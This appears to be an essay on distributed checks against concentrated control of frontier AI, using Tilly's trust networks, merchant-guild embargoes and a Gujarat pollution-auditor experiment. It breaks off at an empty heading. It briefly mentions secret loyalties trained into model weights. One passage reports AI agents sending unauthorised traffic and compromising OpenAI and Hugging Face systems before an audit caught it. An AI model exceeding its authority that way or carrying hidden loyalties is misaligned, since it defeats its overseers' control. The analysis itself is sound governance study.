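# Trust networks and other distributed checks on concentrated control of powerful AI

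## Concentrated control, trust networks and what counts as a check

Control of artificial intelligence is concentrated when one person or a small group, called the controlling actor, decides how to build, use and change a powerful AI system. The controlling actor may be in a government or a company. Today's most capable systems, known in the industry as frontier systems, come from a handful of companies, and a few executives, directors and senior researchers in each company make the most important decisions. Laws can limit a controlling actor. Independent networks of researchers, employees, auditors, users and civil society groups may also be able to do so if their members share what they know and act together. The American sociologist Charles Tilly studied how the most tightly knit networks, which he called trust networks, dealt with rulers over several thousand years. His work offers a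 starting point for asking what such networks could do about AI.

### Who decides

Whoever controls a frontier system controls a long series of decisions, most of them made before anyone outside the company has heard of the system. These include which training data to use, which behaviour to reward in training and how much computing power to use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after earlier ones such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

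Access to a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A company that keeps the weights on machines it controls and serves customers over the internet can refuse a customer, reserve a stronger version for a chosen few or change the model overnight. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up most of that power. The company that hosts a model also writes standing instructions that the model receives before anything a user types. Users often cannot see these instructions, but they exist as text that the writer's colleagues could find. A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, would be stored in the weights, where nobody can simply read it. The people who run the training are best placed to put it there.

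When a state uses the system, both the state and the company that supplies it may have control. The ministry that buys the system decides how to use it, within the contract terms that the company sets and can enforce. Outsiders probably see least in these cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect defence and intelligence systems to produce the fewest public records, and think they are the most likely to cause irreversible harm. They also point out that governments regulate companies they depend on for their operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

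Market share does not measure concentrated control. A company's leaders could hold such control even if the company sold very little and kept its strongest model for its own use. The size of the user base is an even worse measure, because millions of people can use a system without any of them having a say in it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a developer that makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit, which leaves it dominant.

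People with concentrated control still face pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. Companies also face financial pressure to keep going, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A chief executive may therefore be able to go ahead almost alone but have little power to hold back. If so, replacing the chief executive would leave much of the problem unsolved.

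### Trust networks and rulers

In *Trust and Rule* (2005), Tilly defines a trust network as people with strong ties who carry on a major long-term enterprise together and expose it to the risk of one another's malfeasance, mistakes or failures. A tie is strong when its mere existence gives one member a serious claim on another's attention or help. Most networks don't meet this definition. The people who together get a newspaper to your door form a network, but none of them stakes anything precious on the rest. In *Trust networks*, Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, gives the American Medical Association as a counterexample, since no single physician risks much if the others neglect a lobbying campaign. The signatories of an open letter aren't a trust network by this standard either, though employees who would each lose a job if their colleagues backed out come closer.

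Tilly opened his book with the Waldensians, a Christian sect founded by Valdès, who came from a wealthy merchant family in Lyon, gave up his property around 1170 and began a ministry among the city's poor. The church authorities who governed Lyon expelled his followers in 1182, the pope excommunicated them two years later, and they went underground in the Alpine valleys. Their preachers travelled in pairs from household to household and never spoke in public. If one member defected, the others could lose their lives and property. In the single valley of Vallouise, during three years between 1379 and 1386 for which full records exist, the diocese prosecuted at least 300 of them. The confiscations there came to about five thousand florins, roughly 40 per cent of what all of Dauphiné had paid in royal taxes in the prosperous year of 1343. The network survived this persecution and lasted about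 four centuries. It dissolved after the Reformation, when most of its members merged into the new Protestant movements and preachers from Calvin's Geneva gradually drew in many of its congregations.

The Waldensians are an extreme case of what Tilly (2005), in *How and Why Trust Networks Work*, a chapter of the same book, called segregation. Members of a segregated network hide from rulers or keep them at a distance. Under a negotiated connection, members keep their own organisation and bargain with rulers over terms, often through an intermediary body that can act for them, such as a union or a church. Under integration, the network becomes part of the system of rule, as when families send their sons to a national army or workers rely on a state pension in old age.

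Tilly (2007), in *Democracy*, used this scheme to argue that integrating citizens' trust networks into public politics is necessary for democratisation but not sufficient. People who keep everything they value out of the state's reach have little reason to take part in politics and strong reasons to shield themselves from it. Those who put some of it within reach gain a stake in how the government performs and have something they can withdraw. Dutch burghers did this in the seventeenth century by investing heavily in government bonds, and many of the chief investors were magistrates and politicians. Consent then becomes contingent, because citizens pay taxes, serve on juries and go to war on the understanding that they can stop, and Tilly concluded that democracy needs a kind of distrust.

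But integration has to be partial. Theocracies and fascist states also integrated trust networks, so thoroughly that citizens could no longer negotiate. Rulers who gained control of a network commonly used it for their own projects or crippled it by seizing its land, money, labour or information. Any network that hopes to check a controlling actor faces the same difficulty. A network that stays cut off from power is safe but weak. The Waldensians kept their faith for centuries, but nothing in Tilly's account suggests that they changed any decision of the Church. If a network is absorbed by those in power, the ruler may listen to its members, but they have lost their independence. The process by which a checking body comes to serve the actor it should be checking is usually called capture.

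One caution in applying this to AI is that independent networks can be vicious. In the Philadelphia suburb of Southwark in the 1840s, a gang allied with an Irish Catholic fire company lit fires and ambushed the rival Protestant company when it came to put them out. The Protestant firemen started bringing muskets. Tilly thought such bodies served parochial interests at first, but later advanced democracy by drawing isolated groups into politics and giving newcomers practice in running organisations.

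Little makes the other qualification in *The democratic dilemma of trust* (2020), that Tilly explained trust between people but did not have much to offer on trust in institutions. This gap is a problem for AI because a member of the public who reads an auditor's report has no strong tie to the auditor. Tilly's theory may help explain why members of a network stay together under pressure, but it doesn't explain why strangers should believe them. Applying the theory to companies rather than states is also only an analogy, since an engineer can resign far more easily than a heretic could leave Vallouise, and a chief executive can't have her put to death.

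### What counts as a check

A network must do more than object to count as a check. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. Posting a safety report on its website therefore doesn't make a company accountable, because the company doesn't have to answer to any particular forum.

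Bovens defines consequences broadly. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced two courts after allegations of nepotism, and he also counts the collapse of her public image as a consequence. The forum doesn't have to act alone, either. An ombudsman can usually only investigate, expose and recommend, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Networks with no formal powers could therefore count as a check, provided that somebody with power takes up what they find.

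Rosenbacke and colleagues use a stricter definition. They say that control exists when a person can detect a serious problem, challenge and reverse the decision, and stop the system, and has something to lose by failing to do so. Warnings, audits and published reports don't meet this definition. If a decision can't be reversed, the person must be able to intervene before it takes effect, so time matters as much as authority. Their example is from OpenAI, where engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Between those months, the agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

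They also distrust powers that nobody has exercised. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They therefore propose that any company claiming to have a control in place should be able to give a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access to internal systems and staff. These evaluators would fail the test because they have no power to stop anything.

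*Who Can Say No?* is a proposal, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that none of the theories behind it shows that their measures would work. Having both definitions is still useful, because accountability and control can occur separately. A court can hold a company to account by fining it two years after a harmful release, without having had any control over the release. An engineer who halts a training run exercises control, and may never have to justify the decision to anyone.

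Most members of a network can do neither, but they do have what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) describes exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship, as when a user cancels a subscription, and voice as trying to improve it through communication, as when an employee writes to the board. Tilly borrowed the terms to describe democratic citizens, who ordinarily use voice backed by the threat of exit. Voice is often the more stressful and demanding of the two, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's 1970 book.

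*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to members who can leave easily and to members who cannot leave at all, but respond less to those in between. Many people who deal with AI companies are presumably in between, able to leave but only with difficulty. The threat of exit also matters only while the controlling actor needs the people who make it, and that need would shrink if AI systems took over their work.

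### Rival answers to concentration

Advocates of state regulation want governments to set the limits. AI Now Institute's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* looks to effective national enforcement and coordinated global governance. The institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, also raises the main objection. It isn't clear that any single nation can restrain these firms, and while governments fail to coordinate, companies set up their own forums for writing standards, which become the real centre of industry governance. Regulators are also open to capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check the aircraft itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. A state that could command the AI companies outright might also become the controlling actor.

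Others would spread the technology itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues for openness against the view that a race with China rules it out. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, which has no domestic downside for an authoritarian system. The essay acknowledges that dangerous capabilities are a problem for openness, because nobody can responsibly give an unverified stranger a system that would materially help to make a pathogen.

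In a more radical version, communities own the infrastructure and develop small models for particular tasks. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* attributes this version to groups such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, and replies with Marx's objection to the anarchist Proudhon that a change of ownership cannot decentralise production if the production process itself requires centralisation. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing power, set the technical standards and settle disputes between communities. The essay also counts AI Now among the groups that would take authority away from both companies and regulators, but that description fits poorly with AI Now's own appeal to national enforcement.

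The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, prefers intermediary bodies in an essay that Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs...*, attributes to Alex Chalmers. The essay builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users governed, in some cases for centuries. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who set the rules also bore the consequences, noticed violations during their ordinary work, and had several overlapping means of enforcement, so one failure didn't bring down the rest.

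Chalmers proposes that professional bodies, universities and open-source communities do the same for AI in their own fields. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members think unsafe. An insurer can charge doctors more for ignoring professional norms, and a procurement officer can decline to buy. They can all act without waiting for a legislature. They also have knowledge that a central regulator lacks, because oncologists, for example, learn what an AI tool does in cancer care by using it. But a reader who commented on the essay was wary of deferring much to groups such as taxi drivers, who might call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs.

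But Chalmers states the main objection to his own proposal: "No quantity of nested enterprises can resolve the production-side concentration of frontier AI." Nested enterprises is Ostrom's term for local bodies under a higher tier that settles what they cannot. Bodies that govern deployment can refuse a product, and Chalmers expects that enough refusals will force companies to satisfy many of these bodies at once. That seems plausible for a tool sold to hospitals. Refusals do very little about a model that a company keeps for its own use, what goes into a training run, or a hidden loyalty that no buyer can detect. Chalmers leaves the security of model weights and the thresholds for some dangerous capabilities to states.

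The objection is weaker against networks that extend into the companies. Researchers who train the models and evaluators who test them before release take part in production, while the licensing body and the insurer do not. They are also far more vulnerable to the controlling actor, which may pay them, choose what they see and dismiss them.

### Five questions about any network

Whether a network of either kind can limit a controlling actor depends on the answers to five questions.

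- What can the network see? A hospital sees how a finished product behaves. An employee may see the training decision months earlier, but perhaps only her own corner of it, and she may not be free to tell anyone.
- How autonomous is it? Autonomy is the degree to which a network's money, members, information and legal standing do not depend on the actor it checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a blunt version for supervisors: who can fire them, and who pays the pension?
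- What leverage does it have? Leverage is something that the controlling actor needs and the network can withhold, such as labour, custom, data or approval. The Waldensians had autonomy in abundance and almost none of this.
- How do its members act together? They usually face a coordination problem, in which each person would act if enough others did but can't be sure that they will. Strong ties help here, and they are hard to form among thousands of strangers.
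- Who can impose a sanction? A sanction is a cost that someone imposes on the controlling actor for a decision, or a power to stop or reverse that decision. The network may hold this power itself, or it may have to persuade a court, a regulator, a board or a large customer to use theirs.

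## Merchant guilds against medieval rulers

A medieval merchant who took his goods to a foreign city risked having its ruler seize them. The ruler had good reason to promise protection beforehand, but he could also gain by breaking that promise once the goods arrived. The merchant could expect little military help from home, but he had some leverage that the Waldensians lacked, because the ruler wanted the tax on his trade. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds used this leverage to protect merchants. Unlike craft guilds, these were bodies based outside the ruler's territory that supervised their members abroad and could tell all of them to stay away.

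### Embargoes from Sicily to Bruges

Foreign traders risked violence and robbery. Around 1241, in the English town of Boston, a Flemish merchant complained that a local trader had not repaid a loan. English merchants then broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put six of them in the stocks and robbed the others. King Edward I admitted in 1283 that many merchants were staying away from England because their property wasn't safe.

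*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006), a later version of the 1994 article, collects cases in which traders retaliated against rulers. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, who were Jewish, a 10 per cent tariff instead of the 5 per cent that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, on the trade route to the Persian Gulf, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later Tabriz sent ambassadors who promised to repay everything. The Genoese returned, but the ruler failed to protect them, and attackers robbed them and killed many. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they decided that a promise wasn't enough.

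The longest record comes from German merchants in Bruges, the great market of Flanders. They belonged to a Kontor, a local office that any German trader in the city could join. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, and within two years Bruges agreed to new terms. It then kept those terms with the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. On Greif's reading, Bruges had noticed that the Kontor could not make all German merchants observe a boycott, because it had authority only over those in Bruges, and others could arrive from home and take over the business.

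The merchants' home towns did have power over them. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, a group of German towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Norway suffered a famine and made amends. Bremen had refused to join the embargo, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. This alliance of towns became known as the Hanseatic League. Between 1307 and 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed. In 1358 the League imposed another embargo and threatened to permanently exclude anyone who broke it. Bruges tried to split the opposition by offering privileges to Cologne, a member, and to non-members such as Kampen. Cologne refused, and although Kampen accepted, Bruges settled in 1360.

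Embargoes are awkward evidence for a theory about threats, because a threat that always worked would leave no embargo for historians to find. The record shows that cities gave in to some boycotts and endured others. Greif and his co-authors built a model to try to identify which boycotts would make a city give in.

### What the ruler loses when traders leave

In each period of the model, traders decide whether to come to a city, and its ruler decides which of them to protect. The ruler takes a share of the value of trade as tax and pays for protection, and the traders pay their own costs. Each additional trader adds value, but less than the one before. An unprotected trader still pays the tax but loses his goods, and the ruler saves the cost of protecting him. One can also read that saving as the proceeds of robbery.

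These illustrative numbers do not come from the article, and they simplify it slightly by charging costs per trader rather than per unit of value. Suppose each trader brings one unit of goods, and x units are worth 20x − 0.1x² in each period. Protecting a trader costs the ruler 5, the journey costs the trader 5, and the ruler takes half of the value. After both costs, trade yields 10x − 0.1x², which is highest with 50 traders. Trade is then worth 750 before costs. The ruler collects 375, spends 250 on protection and keeps 125, and each trader keeps 2.5.

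If the ruler robs one trader, who never comes back, he saves 5 at once. With 50 traders in the city, the last one adds almost nothing, so the ruler's income falls by only 0.05 a period afterwards. Economists compare a gain now with later losses by using a discount factor, which is what income in the next period is worth relative to income today. At a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent loss starting next period is worth nine times its size per period, or 0.45 here. Robbing the trader therefore pays, and the ruler could rob up to 11 traders at once and still gain more than he lost.

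Greif proves that if only the traders a ruler cheats stay away, honest treatment cannot last at the most valuable volume of trade, whatever the taxes, the costs or the ruler's patience. It can last when trade is smaller. In the illustration, the ruler has reason to treat each trader honestly as long as there are no more than 44. When there are only a few traders, each can protect himself by threatening to leave, but they lose that protection as trade grows because the ruler can more easily do without any one of them.

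A second proposition covers the case where a victim's friends leave too. Honest treatment still fails at the best volume if each robbery drives away only some fixed multiple of the number of victims. This result depends on the proof's assumption that every trader is vanishingly small. Among the 50 traders of the illustration, four departures for each victim would be enough to deter the ruler, since they would cost him 7.2 in all to save 5. If 5,000 traders each brought a hundredth of a unit, 34 would have to leave for each victim. That is still fewer than one in a hundred, so word of mouth might be enough to deter the ruler in a market with a few large traders, and the proposition is too pessimistic about such a market. But the number who must leave for each victim keeps growing as the traders get smaller.

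A guild that learns of the robbery and tells every trader changes this calculation. If all 50 stay away, the ruler loses 125 a period, worth 1,125 today, whereas robbing every one of them would save him only 250. When the whole group leaves, his loss per trader is the average trader's value to him, which is far more than the last trader adds. The guild doesn't have to discover every robbery, because the model assumes only that the guild's chance of discovering one is at least as large as the share of traders robbed. If the ruler robs one trader in 50, that chance is at least 2 per cent, so his expected loss is at least 22.5, more than four times what he saves.

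All this depends on the ruler caring enough about the future. A ruler with a discount factor below two-thirds would gain more by robbing everyone than by protecting them, even if nobody ever came back. A king about to lose a war might well be that impatient.

### Why embargoes leak, and what held them together

The discussion so far has assumed that every trader obeys the guild. In the simplest version of the model, they obey because each expects the ruler to rob anyone who trades during an embargo. Greif finds this hard to believe, since a city desperate for trade would surely welcome the first ship. In the illustration, the first trader to return creates 9.9 of net value, compared with the 0.1 that the fiftieth trader added. Even at the usual tax, the returning trader would make 4.95, nearly double his normal profit, and the ruler could afford to offer him a discount.

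Other traders would follow, and each could trust the ruler as long as no more than 44 came back, for the reason already given. The ruler would then lose 1.8 a period instead of the 125 he had expected. That is equivalent to losing about 16 today, which would deter him from robbing three traders but not four.

A guild therefore needs a way to keep its own members in line. Greif thinks the strongest was the threat of losing privileges at home. A local guild usually had exclusive rights over retail trade in its town, along with exemption from tolls, and a merchant who broke an embargo could lose his share of these benefits. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred such a man from selling, lodging, eating or shipping his wool with the other merchants, and fined anyone who ignored the ban. Genoa also enforced its embargo of Tabriz strictly. A merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China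 and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to answer for it before the board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because he had carried no merchandise.

But the Hanseatic League may have enforced its embargo rules less strictly than they were written. According to *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018), German towns joined embargoes when it suited them, and Bremen was the only town the League ever expelled for refusing to join a blockade. Bremen's merchants did well enough outside the League that they didn't apply to return for 74 years. When the Prussian towns stayed out of an embargo of Flanders in 1388, the League chose not to expel them. Cologne ignored an embargo of England in the 1430s and openly sold wine to Flanders during an embargo in 1451.

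Von der Fehr and Harbord argue instead that boycotts held because guilds refused to return until the city had compensated the victims. A city that can recover all its trade by paying a few people has a strong reason to pay. Until it does, it also has a reason to rob anyone who breaks the embargo, because the guild won't defend him. Merchants who expect this will stay at home without anyone forcing them. In the illustration, a ruler with 44 embargo-breakers in his market could save 220 by leaving them unprotected, and then regain all of the guild's trade for about 5 by compensating the one original victim.

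Bruges certainly paid German merchants. A list of ten payments between 1360 and 1498 includes 11,100 Flemish pounds in 1392 for confiscated goods. The record is harder to reconcile with the theory's other claim, that traders who broke an embargo would expect the city to rob them. Bruges offered privileges to attract embargo-breakers in 1358, and the Prussian towns traded in Flanders throughout the embargo of 1388. It seems more likely that embargoes held when most members had something to gain from them, and that otherwise neither expulsion nor compensation could keep them in place.

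### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Members also have to recognise a violation. In the model the guild either discovers a robbery or it doesn't, but medieval agreements were often vague and news travelled slowly, so merchants could disagree in good faith about whether a city had broken its word. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, took up this problem for citizens and their governments. He argues that officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, and he treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose positions differ.

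His argument is easiest to follow with one ruler and two groups of citizens. If both groups resist an abuse, the ruler falls. If only one resists, he survives and that group is worse off for having resisted. He can therefore take from the first group and give part of the proceeds to the second. The second group does better by keeping quiet, at least if it doesn't expect the first to help when it is abused itself. Each group may even sincerely believe that what happened to the other was not a violation. Bruges did something similar after 1282 without having to share anything with the Italians and Spaniards, because leaving them alone was enough to keep them trading while it mistreated the Germans.

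The remedy is a standard that everyone knows in advance, so that each group can expect the others to judge an act the same way. In a democracy, a constitution can serve this purpose. Merchants set such standards on a smaller scale. Flemish buyers of English wool all agreed in 1261 to stop trading with anyone who used false weights or sold falsely dressed wool and then refused to make amends, and they appointed one man in each of their cities to judge complaints. The Bruges settlement of 1360 set out the Germans' privileges in enough detail that neither side could easily reinterpret them.

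People who want to check an AI company have a harder version of this problem. An unsafe training decision is not as easy to define as false weight. Researchers who would all stop work over a serious breach might still do nothing because half of them don't think one has occurred. Even if they agree, each may wait for somebody else to speak first. A company can also share the gains with some of its critics by offering them access, money or a seat on a committee.

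### Whom the guilds served

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie rejects the view that guilds protected trade. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) argues that institutions like these arise and survive because of political conflicts over who gets what. *Social Capital and Collusion*, her earlier paper with the economist Roberta Dessí, sets out the historical case against the 1994 model. Most merchant guilds, it points out, were local bodies with a monopoly from their own ruler. Only a minority were active abroad, so the dangers of foreign travel can hardly explain why guilds existed. Guilds also made trade less safe by fighting one another over privileges, both in court and with weapons. The big trading centres typically held half a dozen rival guilds, and a ruler who cheated one could usually count on the others to stay. Guilds also gave rulers lump sums, cheap loans and military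 help in return for the right to exclude outsiders from trade.

In reply, Greif accepts that guilds often had other purposes, but asks why powerful rulers would have helped foreigners to organise if a guild were only a cartel. A cartel should also shrink trade, and he finds that trade grew where guilds won secure terms. His most precise figures come from Genoese trade with North Africa, which never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160 and rose to 1,057 after a security agreement in 1161. This example is weaker than it looks, because the agreement also lowered customs duties a little and Greif himself notes that Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies. Fear of a boycott may therefore have had little to do with the increase.

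Dessí and Ogilvie also offer an answer to his question about the rulers. A ruler who relied on tax collectors had to let them keep a good part of the revenue, because they knew far more about local trade than he did. The collectors rarely had enough capital to pay him for that advantage in advance. A guild could do so by pooling its members' money, so the ruler gained from selling it a monopoly. Dessí and Ogilvie focus on local guilds, but they extend the argument to explain why rulers also welcomed foreign ones.

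The two accounts are less opposed than the debate's tone suggests. A guild that can keep members out of a city during a boycott can probably keep newcomers out at other times. In the illustration, 50 traders each earn 2.5 a period, but 44 would each earn 2.8, so the members have a reason to exclude six people. Von der Fehr and Harbord likewise conclude that a guild seeking profits for its members would want a different volume of trade than the city would. The later history of the Hanseatic League fits both accounts. Greif says it first made trade in northern Europe safer and then, once its own rights were secure, crushed rival groups of traders whether or not they were more efficient.

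Ogilvie's evidence seriously weakens the claim that guilds were good for society, but it does much less to weaken the claim that organised withdrawal could force a city to make concessions. Critics of an AI company could win real concessions in the same way and keep most of the benefit for themselves. For example, a network of researchers might bargain for its own access and job security and leave users no safer than before.

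The sociologist Dylan Riley raises a different worry in *The Civic Foundations of Fascism in Europe* (2010). He studied Italy, Spain and Romania between 1870 and 1945 and concluded that the growth of cooperatives, mutual-aid societies and rural associations helped fascism to develop. Many political thinkers since Tocqueville have instead expected voluntary associations to protect democracy. In Italy, fascism was strongest in the north and centre, where such associations were densest. Riley argues that they taught people to organise and demand representation, while established politicians failed to build alliances broad enough to meet those demands. Fascists could then claim to represent the nation better than parliament did.

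Three countries are too few to establish how much of this was due to associations and how much to war, class conflict and economic crisis. Other countries with many active associations, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, stayed democratic between the wars, and Riley's own explanation requires a political failure as well as strong associations. His argument is evidence against assuming that more networks will mean more restraint on power, but it doesn't show that networks tend towards tyranny. In Weingast's terms, the group that a ruler favours can also be organised, which makes it more useful to him.

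The guild model explains why a network's size and unity can matter more than its members' courage. An engineer at an AI company with thousands of staff is in much the same position as the fiftieth trader, since her resignation alone would barely slow the work. If a large part of the staff could credibly threaten to leave together, the company would risk losing most of its capacity to build anything. That threat would weaken if the company could quickly hire replacements, or if enough of the staff expected to do better by staying. The model does not predict what members want or imply that people outside the guild will benefit.

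## An experiment with paid auditors in Gujarat

An auditor can put pressure on a company by refusing to give it a clean report, but a company that chooses its own auditor can hire a more agreeable one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants, then measured whether the reports became more accurate and the plants polluted less.

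### Auditors whom the plants paid

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants and didn't have enough staff to inspect them all.

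Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

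Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, although the visits, samples and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. An auditor could hardly have taken all the measurements for 10,000 rupees. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so a firm known to be lenient could expect more work. One honest auditor couldn't change this, because her clients would hire someone else.

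The reported numbers were also suspicious. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of small particles and droplets that damages health, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit, and only 7 per cent exceeded it. This could have had an innocent explanation. Plants might have saved money by cleaning up just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet.

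The researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors. In these backchecks, only 19 per cent of the readings fell just below the limit and 59 per cent exceeded it. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a low one properly.

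### New rules for half the plants

The plants were in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary system for comparison. The new rules had four parts.

- The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report showed. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
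- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

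Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some of the comparison plants. Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system had reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks found them. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. The standard error was 3.9 points, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. Roughly three plants in ten filed no report in a given year, but the reduction was still 19 points after the researchers adjusted for this.

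The improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, with a standard error of 2.2. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

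The evidence that pollution fell is weaker. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average. The standard error was 0.10, so the true reduction could plausibly have been between about 0.02 and 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also influenced by a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and it drops to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. However, Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

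The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's records suggest this was because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When its inspectors found a reading between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. The auditors couldn't punish anyone themselves, so the effect of their work depended on how the regulator would respond to their reports.

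### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules received the whole package, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution under the new rules declined during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at comparison plants became more accurate after a backcheck.

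Higher pay alone would probably not have worked. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the average price of an ordinary audit, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping it. Unless somebody checked, an auditor would have earned more by taking the fee and making up the numbers. Backchecks without random assignment would also have been weak, because an auditor who wanted the plant to rehire her would still have gained from being lenient. Duflo and colleagues' argument that each part of the reform depends on the others is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it.

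The treatment also included the regulator's support. The regulator wrote to the plants that the new rules applied, and it had a record of acting on violations, having cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. A network of auditors without such a regulator might have produced equally honest reports but no change in pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and backcheckers might start colluding if it went on longer.

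### More inspections, little less pollution

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the pollution standards, but that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit. The increases in inspections and citations would therefore have made the programme look more successful than it was.

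The problem seems to have been that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, which bore most of the cost of enforcement. In the 2014 version, the researchers estimated that an average inspection in the programme cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. Their later simulations suggest that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

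However, Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits probably worked better than extra inspections because they covered the dirtiest plants along with the rest, which gave the regulator evidence against the plants it was most willing to punish.

### What Gujarat kept

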